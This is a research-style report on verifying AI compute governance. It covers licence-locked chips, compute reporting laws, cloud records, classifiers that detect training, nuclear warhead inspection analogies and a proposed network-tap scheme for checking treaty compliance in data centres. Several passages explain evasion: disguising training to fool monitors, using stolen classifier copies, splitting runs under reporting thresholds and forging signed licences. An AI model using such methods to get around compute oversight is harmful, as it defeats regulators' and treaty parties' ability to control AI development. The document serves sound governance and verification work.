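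All of these measures have to be in place before the chips leave the factory. The issuer would have to build in replacement public keys and a way to retire old ones, store the matching private keys separately, and rehearse the change. Longer licences would give the issuer more time to recover from a failure, but they would also let a rule-breaker keep working for longer after losing permission. Petrie suggests licences that last for days. A three-month licence would protect data centres from almost any outage, but a rule-breaker could keep working for up to three months.

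### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Ansari sorts the people who might attack governance hardware into three tiers:

- **Commercial actors** would mostly exploit faulty software or disguise their work. Signed firmware and similar existing protections can deal with much of this.
- **Well-resourced groups outside government** could also attack selected chips with commercial laboratory tools.
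- **States** could edit circuits or reverse-engineer a whole design.

Ansari argues that tamper-evident hardware would be enough, because even states could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one. With Petrie's off-switches, for example, if an attacker had to disable 500 blocks on each of 10,000 chips, that would require 5 million circuit edits. At one edit an hour, a single machine would need about 570 years.

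The argument is less convincing for cheap attacks such as TEE.fail, which one technician could repeat across a large data centre in days. Ansari also doubts that a block of 40,000 transistors has enough room for protections against attack. Some of the missing protections would hide secrets, and Petrie's main design does not need those because it keeps no secrets on the chip. But detecting deliberate electrical faults would still take extra space.

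Tamper evidence can also deter only cheats who want to stay hidden, such as a company that fears inspectors or a government secretly breaking a treaty. But an off-switch is supposed to work against a government that has openly left the treaty, and such a government doesn't care whether inspectors find broken seals. Petrie and Aarne therefore say that enforcing future rules requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can get around those rules.

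Supply-chain attacks scale much better, because a state that planted a weakness during design or manufacture could put it into an entire production run. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished devices. Sampling one device in 1,000 gives inspectors a 63% chance of picking at least one altered device if 1,000 were altered, and a more than 99.9% chance if 10,000 were.

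Sampling finds chips that differ from the approved design, but it doesn't find a weakness in the design itself, because chips with that weakness still match. To address this, Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries develop the design jointly and justify each choice to one another. If the countries can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. In their illustration, this raises the cost from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price.

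Stealing a signing key can compromise as many chips as corrupting a production run. Neither seals nor sampling can reveal the theft, because a chip that runs on a forged licence is physically untouched and its circuits match the approved design. Inspectors would have to compare each chip's record of the licences it has used with the issuer's own list, which the issuer should store away from the servers that sign licences.

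## Reporting of training compute by developers and cloud companies

The laws on training compute now in force rely on the developer to add up the operations in its own training run and tell the government when the total passes a threshold. They do not depend on meters or locks inside chips. Because the developer writes the report itself, it can break such a rule without attacking anyone's computer.

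### Thresholds and who reports

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that the model will cross it. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. If the developer does not notify the Commission, and the Commission learns of the model some other way, the Commission can place the model in the stricter category without a notification.

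Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they reach. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The other method calculates training compute from the model's design. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the standard formula, C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the formula gives about 15.6 trillion tokens.

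According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer's estimate of training compute is allowed to be off by up to 30%, and developers must keep records of their method. An honest estimate for a run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore fall just below the threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Rahman, the law requires transparency and incident reports, bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and sets penalties of up to $1 million. The maximum penalty is small compared with the tens of millions of dollars spent on training GPT-4, which used about a fifth of the law's threshold for operations.

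A federal order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The government revoked the order in January 2025. The EU and California rules put their duties on developers.

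### Who checks the figures

In April 2026, Ansari found that regulators had no independent technical check on reported compute. The EU has since gained more power to investigate. Its AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it, including its source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules also covered access to model weights and the computers that host them.

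An inspector with access to the weights could count them, so the developer could misstate only the amount of training data. These powers help the Commission investigate a report it already doubts, but they do not let it continuously measure what developers train.

### Records at the cloud companies

A regulator could check a developer's reported training compute against the records of the cloud company that rented out the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) found that cloud companies already collect most of the data needed for this for billing, maintenance and fraud detection, although they do not normally look at customers' code or data. The paper also assessed which records a dishonest customer could falsify. The table extends this assessment to intruders and dishonest cloud companies, based on who controls each record.

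| Record | Could an intruder falsify it? | Could a dishonest customer? | Could a dishonest cloud company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Yes, by using a stolen account | Yes, much of it | Yes, by skipping the checks or inventing results |
| Billing records and chip-hours | Only by breaking into the billing system | Hardly or not at all | Yes, but its invoices must match the customer's payments |
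| Power draw and network traffic | Only by breaking into the monitoring system | Not the readings, but it can change its work to look different, probably at a cost in speed | Yes in its own logs, but not on the electricity supplier's meter |
| Activity inside each chip | Only by breaking into the monitoring system | As for power draw | Yes, because it controls the software that takes the readings |

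*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that the US government require identity checks on customers who buy AI computing, like those banks carry out. Few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so a cloud company can investigate each one closely. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods banks use for high-risk clients, such as commissioning intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners.

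An intruder who uses a stolen account gets around these checks because the name on file belongs to a genuine customer. But on chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes at least 278,000 chip-hours, and the account's owner would probably notice the bill unless the intruder also altered the billing records.

Chip-hours are the hardest record for a customer to fake, because the cloud company assigns the chips. They also limit how much computation the customer could have done. A customer with 10,000 of these chips for 90 days cannot have performed more than 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that cloud records do not cover developers that own their chips. Those developers keep all the records themselves, even when they are under suspicion.

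Outside intruders usually have less reason to falsify compute records than the companies do. A spy can learn a lot by reading the records but gains little by changing them. The main exception is a thief who steals computing time and edits the logs to hide it. If the regulator received a copy of the logs every day, it could spot later edits, but not an entry that was false from the start.

### Recognising a training run

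Chip-hours measure the amount of computing but not its purpose. In *workload classification*, a cloud company uses signs such as power draw and memory use to try to tell training from answering users' queries, without reading the customer's data.

Ansari cites classifiers with 95% accuracy, as do Heim and colleagues. That figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which tested how well a classifier could identify the kind of neural network a job was running. The test used 3,430 jobs from an MIT supercomputer, which *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) had described. All of these were AI training jobs that the researchers had run and labelled themselves, so the test did not show whether the classifier could tell training from other work. It also did not include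 any attempts to fool the classifier.

Even a genuine 5% error rate could be too high. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs a month and has to report ten of them. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of the others, the company will have about 500 false alarms to investigate.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a newer classifier could detect deliberately disguised training. Every second, the classifier checks nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari also tested it on 20 families of disguise, each time on a family it had not seen. Its accuracy averaged 92.2%, and it caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once,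 as large runs do.

Disguised training was hardest to detect when the attacker had a copy of an earlier version of the classifier. That version missed up to 94% of this attacker's training. After the researchers retrained the classifier on other attacks, it caught 43–87% of the kinds of attack it had not seen. Regulators would therefore have to keep their classifier secret, or retrain it quickly after a theft.

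These results also assume that the chip's readings are genuine. A cloud company that controls the software could invent readings or replay ones from an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari propose preventing this by having the hardware protect and sign the readings. This relies on the same kinds of keys as remote attestation.

An inspector could instead bring separate equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. They used five-second recordings to distinguish between training, answering queries and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried disguising training in four ways, which cut its speed by 28–69%, and their best detector still caught at least 98% of the disguised training. But they tested only one chip, and inspectors would need access to the data centre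 and a way to protect the probe from tampering.

### A hidden one per cent, and a run in 58 pieces

Small inaccuracies in a data centre's records can hide a lot of computing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and its owner lists 100 of them as broken while using them for training. At top speed, those 100 chips together do 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. At a more realistic 40% of top speed, they need about 290 days.

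Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations this way would take more than three years even at full speed, so a 1% error matters little for that rule. But the same error could hide a violation of a treaty with a stricter limit, such as the proposed ban on training above 10²⁴ operations that Rahman discusses. If a regulator accepted a 30% error in the records of the whole data centre, the unexplained chips could reach the EU's threshold in 39 days at full speed.

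The false list of broken chips might look normal. According to figures Rahman cites, Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about five failures a day. If each failure put an eight-chip server out of action for two or three days, about 100 chips would be unavailable at any time because of real failures. An inspector would have to examine the machines to find out whether the listed chips were really broken.

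A developer can keep a large training run out of cloud companies' reports by splitting it into smaller runs, even if every company keeps perfect records. Training the language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer divides a run of that size into 58 runs of 10²² operations each. If cloud companies had to report only single runs above 10²³ operations, none of the 58 would be reported.

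A customer might split a training run into smaller pieces to stay below the reporting threshold, much as bank customers break up a large payment to avoid automatic reports, which banks call structuring. A cloud company can counter this by adding up everything one customer does. If the customer uses several cloud companies, those companies have to share information and check identities well enough to link accounts under different names. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer that stays below the threshold at each company may still be using chips at a suspicious rate.

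Splitting a training run makes it harder for others to notice, but does not remove the developer's duty to report under EU law, because the threshold applies to all the computation used to train a model.

### Gaps that better security would not close

Stronger logins can reduce account theft, outside copies of logs can reduce tampering, and signed chip readings can reduce forgery. These measures don't prevent splitting, because a developer can conceal that 58 jobs belong together without breaching the cloud companies' computers. Rahman also calculates that a determined developer could exceed existing thresholds by spreading training over many small sites, at extra cost.

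Other gaps come from how the rules define a large model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could add 9 × 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ and stay below that threshold. Distilling one model into another can also produce a capable model with far less compute than the original model needed.

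Better algorithms have a similar effect. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need only about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two years. A developer could then build an equally capable model and truthfully report that it fell below the threshold.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict. Ansari reports that training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, so more models cross the threshold over time. One proposal he cites would raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ operations and review it regularly. That would reduce the number of reports, but it would also exempt more models that are capable because their algorithms are efficient. Regulators would need to test models' capabilities as well as measure their training compute.

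### Cross-checks against other people's records

A false report is easier to expose if it can be checked against records that the reporting company does not control. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using energy data, customs records and financial transactions for this.

An electricity supplier's meter readings could reveal that a company is using many chips it reported as idle. If each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts when busy, 10,000 chips draw 12 megawatts. Secretly running a third of them would add about 4 megawatts, but running 100 would add only 0.12 megawatts, which could be too little to distinguish from normal changes in demand and cooling. Meter readings also can't be used to distinguish training from other heavy computing. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms.

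A regulator can check the declared size of a data centre against chip sales. If the manufacturer sold a company 10,000 chips and the company declares 5,000, the regulator can ask where the rest are. Customs data can help with imported chips but omit those made domestically. Even if the count is accurate, the company could easily hide a training run, because 10,000 chips at 40% of top speed can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year, enough for 12 runs at the EU threshold. The company would therefore also have to account for how it used the chips.

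When a developer rents chips, the regulator can compare the cloud company's invoices with the developer's payments. To hide a run, the two companies would have to falsify both sets of accounts or route the payments through a shell company. Employees may know about a hidden or divided run even when the accounts match, and they can now report it to the European Commission through a secure channel.

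## Weapons inspection with equipment that neither side trusts

Cross-checks work when someone other than the suspect holds a useful record, but inspectors verifying a nuclear warhead usually have none. The warhead, the building and the guards all belong to the state under inspection, and a careful measurement of the warhead could reveal how to build one. Physicists have worked on this problem since the 1960s and have found it hard to build a measuring device that two rivals will both accept.

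Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly avoided the problem by focusing on missiles and bombers. The last of them, New START, counted only deployed strategic warheads and expired in February 2026 (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*). If a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to check that each one was real. Otherwise a state could dismantle a dummy and hide the real weapon.

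Warheads give off radiation that can identify the materials inside, but detailed readings could also let an inspector work out the design. The United States tested inspections in the 1960s. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes a 1969 report's finding that demonstrating the destruction of weapons in existing plants would reveal many classified details "even at the lowest level of intrusion".

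### Authentication and certification

In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) separate two kinds of trust. *Authentication* is how the inspectors gain confidence in the equipment's integrity, meaning that it reports the true state of the object. *Certification* is how the host makes sure that the equipment gives away no secrets.

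It is fairly easy to provide equipment that only one side has to trust. Suppose the inspectors bring their own detector. The host fears it contains a hidden transmitter, so it takes the detector away and examines it. The inspectors then fear that the host has added a switch that makes a dummy warhead pass, so they want to examine the detector again, which revives the host's fear. Each side therefore wants to be the last to handle it. The inspectors can't resolve their doubts by examining the detector after the inspection either, because a device that has measured a warhead may contain secrets, and the host will generally refuse to hand it over.

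The host wants complete confidence, while the inspectors have to settle for what the Los Alamos paper calls "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues argue that this is less unfair than it looks, because either side can veto the equipment and, under most treaties, the host of one inspection will be the inspector at the next.

### Information barriers

The usual proposal is an *information barrier*, a device that takes a detailed measurement, keeps it hidden and shows only "pass" or "fail". It can check whether the object has agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, or whether it matches a template, which is a stored measurement of a warhead that the inspectors already believe is real.

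The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, worked on a barrier of the first kind from 1996 to 2002. According to Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010), in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, this Trilateral Initiative settled on three attributes:

- The container holds plutonium.
- The plutonium has at most one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, which makes it suitable for weapons.
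- Its mass is above a minimum agreed for each site.

The partners built and demonstrated a prototype, and their working group found no technical obstacle to using it. But their goal was fairly modest, since the scheme did not try to prove that the plutonium had come from a warhead. They also left authentication unresolved. If the IAEA built the equipment, the two states might need 18 months to review it. The partners preferred that the states build several copies, so that the IAEA could take a sample away to study and seal the rest. They also had not decided what would happen if an object failed inspection.

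The project ended for political reasons. The Americans wanted to submit whole plutonium cores, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative could not get permission to negotiate an agreement, and new governments in both countries lost interest. According to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020), the United States once certified a barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors had no way to authenticate the barrier.

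Britain and Norway began a new attempt in 2007, the first such collaboration between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons. They built two prototypes to a joint design, mostly from ordinary commercial parts. The first version detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material, and deleted its data as soon as it showed a green or red light. The two governments' report *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes tests of a later version on plutonium in 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. The team had to improve the device's accuracy after those tests. They also wrote the software twice, in a high-level language and in low-level assembly code, to find out which was easier to authenticate. The two governments still called the device a research tool and expected difficulties using it in real inspections.

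Some difficulties had little to do with electronics. In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Norwegians played the inspectors. The UK government (2012) records that the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection. But the host would not explain how the warhead containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals would work or whether the host could fool the detector. Fire and explosives rules also limited their time in the building. They left with an incomplete picture of the site and no suitable inspection plan.

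### Choosing among identical devices

MacArthur and colleagues proposed a procedure that gives both sides some assurance without letting either have the last private look:

1. Both sides design the device together.
2. The host examines several identical copies.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home.
4. The inspectors take the second copy apart in their own laboratory.
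5. Both sides test the first copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it on the warhead.

The host knows it has checked every copy, but it can't predict which one the inspectors will use. Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors use one and take another home. The host's best plan is to tamper with five. The chance that the inspectors use an altered copy and take home a clean one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If they take five copies home, the host does best by tampering with one, and its chance of success falls to 10%.

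These figures hold only if the inspectors can recognise an altered copy. A paper in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) explains why they might not. Researchers had shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its transistors, a change that inspection methods could not reliably detect. Other changes might take effect only at a certain temperature, which the inspectors might never reproduce at home. Random selection, like the sampling of finished chips, also misses a weakness in the shared design.

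Testing the device on site is also awkward, because a realistic test needs kilograms of weapons material, which the host owns, and the host would know which sample was in the machine. MacArthur and colleagues knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host could allow. They also warned that guarding many copies of the device could become cumbersome and expensive.

### A processor from the 1970s

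If modern chips are too complicated to check, inspectors could use old ones. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Enthusiasts have mapped the whole circuit and built working replicas. The chip's designers are also unlikely to have planted a flaw for use in warhead inspections, since nobody had yet imagined using the chip for them.

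Kütt and Glaser added two circuit cards and a standard gamma-ray detector. The machine records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection, and sorts them by energy into 12 bins. It then compares the count in each bin, Mᵢ, with the template's count, Tᵢ, using this formula:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

A small total means the object resembles the template, and both sides agree beforehand on the largest acceptable total. In the test, a cobalt-60 source stood in for the genuine warhead, and the fake was the same source with a little caesium-137 added. The machine measured each one 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. The program is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for a person to read through.

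The prototype had measured only small laboratory sources, and its new circuit cards would need checking too. Kütt and Glaser concluded that after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a viable information barrier, meaning one that a host would allow to measure classified objects and that also gave inspectors high confidence in the result.

A template is a secret that somebody has to store. Glaser and colleagues later proposed keeping it on a punched card. The inspectors pick a warhead that they have good reason to believe is real, perhaps from a deployed missile, and the device confirms that the warhead matches the card. The device also displays a hash of the card. If the hash is the same at later inspections, the host has not swapped the card. The researchers tried the comparison on readings from a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, and all 100 repeated measurements passed.

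### Measurements that never record the secret

A *zero-knowledge* check never collects the secret, so it doesn't have to protect it as an information barrier does. The INMM paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, X, without telling him the number. She prepares two buckets that each contain 100 − X marbles. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both buckets. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in each and learns nothing about X. If the cups differ, she has at best a 50% chance of passing each round, so five rounds would catch her about 97% of the time.

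*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates a way to compare objects using neutrons without revealing their design. A neutron beam passes through an object towards tubes of gel, in which neutrons create visible bubbles. Before the inspection, the host secretly gives each tube as many bubbles as the genuine warhead would prevent from forming. The inspectors choose which set of tubes goes with which object. If an object matches the warhead, every tube ends up with about the same total as it would with no object in the beam, so neither the totals nor their random variation reveals anything about the design.

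In the experiment, arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes stood in for warheads, and the expected total was about 1,200 bubbles per tube. The matching object produced a flat result, and three altered ones stood out clearly. The fourth alteration, which replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one, was harder to detect. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed about 1.3% of the time.

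The tubes contain no electronics to hack. If the host prepares them properly, they also hold no secret, so inspectors can examine them afterwards. When the object and the tubes don't match, the totals form a partial image of the difference. The risk of exposure discourages cheating, but an honest host who mixed up two sets of tubes could also reveal part of its design.

Fast neutrons are also poor at distinguishing isotopes, the variants of an element with different atomic masses. A state could exploit this by substituting a less valuable grade of plutonium. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) uses slower neutrons, because each isotope absorbs these at its own energies. The host puts a filter of secret composition in the beam, so the inspectors see only the combined effect of filter and object. They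 measure the reference warhead and the candidate through the same filter, and if the results differ, the candidate is a fake.

Engel and Danagoulian used molybdenum and tungsten in place of plutonium, and could detect a wrong mixture in about five minutes per object. A fake with the wrong shape passed when the neutron beam hit it head-on, but failed when they turned it by 45 or 90 degrees. The main limitation is that a warhead's explosives block slow neutrons. Based on one public estimate of a Soviet design, they would weaken the beam about a thousandfold. Technicians would therefore have to remove the plutonium core first, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody swapped it on the way to the test.

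Even a measurement that reveals almost nothing can be risky if inspectors repeat it often enough. A related design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives inspectors a single number per X-ray exposure. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) showed in simulation that about 1,030 of these numbers were enough to reconstruct the layers of simple spheres. The simulation assumed perfect symmetry and left out the secret foil that protects the real measurement, so it did not break the MIT design. The result is still a good reason for a treaty to limit the number of exposures.

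### Progress since the thirty-year verdict

The most promising recent device combines a secret filter with a very simple information barrier. Kowitt and colleagues built a circuit with no digital processing from about 500 ordinary parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal. Slow neutrons reach the detector later than fast ones, so the circuit can select an energy by counting only the neutrons that arrive during a set interval. It counts neutrons at two energies, only one of which uranium-235 absorbs.

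The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. But the samples were flat plates, much simpler than a warhead. Kowitt and colleagues also left open how to check where the parts came from, and how to authenticate the detector, the power supply and the neutron source. An attacker could tamper with any of those three devices without altering the 500 parts.

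In *Confirming dismantlement of nuclear warheads while protecting sensitive information* (2025), Sandia National Laboratories describes another method it is trying, which is to look for radioactive traces in a warhead's non-nuclear parts on their way to disposal. Measurements at American weapons plants were still being planned in July 2025.

Kütt and Glaser's conclusion therefore still holds. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state. There is currently little political demand for the equipment. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) reports that nothing has replaced New START and that meaningful steps towards disarmament have stopped.

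### Iraq in the 1990s and Karaj in 2021

Host countries have good reason to worry about inspectors' equipment. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM installed cameras at Iraqi sites, and radio relay stations carried the pictures to Baghdad. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence operatives had hidden antennas in those stations and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications, without UNSCOM's knowledge.

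The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The espionage was only one reason for the breakdown, but it supported Iraq's long-standing complaint that the inspectors were spies. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later, and Iraq did not readmit weapons inspectors until November 2002. Certifying the cameras would not have protected Iraq, because even if the cameras worked as promised, the masts that transmitted their pictures could be used to intercept the army's communications.

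An accusation was enough to disrupt monitoring at Karaj in Iran. In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a workshop there that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The attack destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras and damaged another, and Iran removed all four. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have hacked the cameras to prepare the attack. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, called this absurd. The agency wanted to know what had happened to the destroyed camera's missing memory.

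In December Iran agreed to accept new cameras, and the IAEA offered a sample for Iranian security officials to examine in front of its inspectors. By then the agency had gone about six months without cameras in the workshop. Iran kept the new recordings under a policy adopted earlier that year, so the agency could not view them. No public evidence showed that anyone had hacked the cameras. An agreed procedure for examining and replacing suspect equipment might have shortened the gap, though it could not have forced Iran to cooperate.

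### What carries over to AI

Researchers draw different conclusions about how far nuclear experience applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Baker's argument that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if it concentrates on chips and if governments prepare the methods in advance. By contrast, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will do harm. The two positions are compatible, because inspectors can count chips without knowing how a model will behave.

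Several techniques from weapons inspection should transfer well to AI, and some designs for monitoring data centres already borrow them. Rivals can design equipment jointly, let inspectors choose among identical copies at the last moment, and keep the parts that handle secrets few and simple. They can also commit to records before anyone checks them. Under the scheme in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), states exchange protected inventories of their warheads and can later challenge each other to reveal selected entries. An AI company could commit to its list of computing jobs in the same way. As with daily copies of a cloud company's logs, this would expose later edits but not a job left out from the start.

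AI checks differ from warhead checks most in the amount of data. A warhead check compares one unchanging object with a reference and needs one answer, so a device with 500 parts or an Apple IIe can be enough. An AI check may have to cover thousands of chips whose work changes every second. If a processor like the 6502, running at a million cycles per second, needed ten cycles to read each byte, it would take 231 days to read 2 terabytes of model weights once. Inspectors would therefore need modern chips for much of the work, and nobody can fully examine those chips.

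False alarms are a problem for location checks and workload classifiers, but they matter less in warhead inspections. The threshold suggested by Glaser and colleagues would wrongly reject a genuine warhead about once in 1,000 measurements, and inspectors could measure it again.

Inspectors of AI systems also lack an equivalent of the reference warhead. A hash can identify an approved model, but no single template can represent every lawful training run, because lawful runs differ and companies keep changing their methods.

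Inspecting AI is easier than inspecting nuclear warheads in one respect. Warhead designs stay sensitive for decades, while a leading model may be only months ahead of models that anyone can download. An AI company might therefore accept a small risk of leaks that a nuclear state would refuse, at least for older models.

Disarmament is harder to verify for AI than for nuclear weapons because software can be copied. Inspectors who watch technicians dismantle a genuine warhead know that it no longer exists, but if they watch a company delete a model, another copy may survive elsewhere. Chips can't be copied like this, so inspectors would learn more by accounting for every chip than by watching a company delete its files.

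## Verifying an AI treaty inside data centres

Counting a country's chips shows how much computing it could do, but not what it uses them for. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let countries keep running existing AI services if inspectors could confirm that the chips were not being used to train dangerous new models. The data centres that house these chips also hold model weights and customers' conversations, so no government would let a rival inspect them without safeguards.

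*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way to check compliance with a treaty without revealing a country's AI secrets to its rival. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and Cankaya published it partly to attract corrections. It assumes that the government being checked, called the prover, colludes with all its domestic companies to break the treaty in secret. It also assumes that the government doing the checking, called the verifier, wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data, and that both governments have the best hackers in the world.

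Cankaya wants to check more than the amount of training. A treaty might permit only approved models and ban uses such as covert influence campaigns. A country running an approved model for a banned purpose would use its chips normally, so the number of operations and the split between training and answering queries would not reveal the violation. The proposed system therefore keeps evidence of every forward pass (a single run of data through a model).

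### One request, from arrival to verdict

Suppose someone sends a question to a model running on a *pod*, a group of a few hundred AI chips. All traffic between the pod and the outside world passes a *network tap*, a device that copies whatever crosses a cable. The system then works like this:

1. The question arrives and the answer leaves through the same fibre. The tap copies both, mixed in with everything else on the line.
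2. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets and sends only the hashes out of the building. It has no means of telling a question from a file transfer.
3. The prover and the verifier both receive the hashes and note when they arrived.
4. The prover stores the traffic and lists which hashes belong to which piece of work. It also recomputes the hashes, to make sure the tap has sent nothing else.
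5. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them to a sealed room in the prover's building.
6. The prover supplies the matching traffic, along with the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
7. At least three computers in the room, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, compare the traffic with the hashes and repeat the calculation. They also check that the treaty allows the model and what the user did with it.
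8. If the computers all reach the same verdict, both governments receive it. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

If the work was lawful, the verifier learns only that the challenged hashes passed. The prover can't invent an innocent account after seeing the challenge, because the verifier already holds the hashes. A prover that can't produce matching traffic fails the check. If the traffic matches but the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned.

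The verifier can also use the stored records to recheck old traffic with better software, so a party that cheated would have to evade later checks as well as current ones.

Training is harder to monitor this way because the chips exchange far more data with one another. The monitored group might have to include every chip in the training run, or else taps would have to sample the very fast links inside the data centre.

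### Glass, one-way links and guards

Nobody has found a way to prove to two rivals that a complicated chip does only what it is supposed to do, as decades of work on warhead inspection showed. Cankaya proposes that each side rely on its own electronics and share only parts simple enough for both to inspect.

The most important shared part is the *optical splitter*. The simplest kind is made of glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one leaves through several. It contains no software, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. A splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives the prover an exact copy of whatever the verifier receives. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes this as placing the root of trust in physics.

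A *data diode* is a link that carries signals in only one direction. The verifier's challenges could enter the sealed room through an optical fibre with only a laser at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end. The prover can monitor the fibre for light travelling out of the room.

The prover may still suspect that the tap hides a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses. To remove such signals, the prover's own relay converts the light to electricity and back, and sends the hashes on in batches or at random times. The relay could alter the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of its output back to the verifier's device for comparison.

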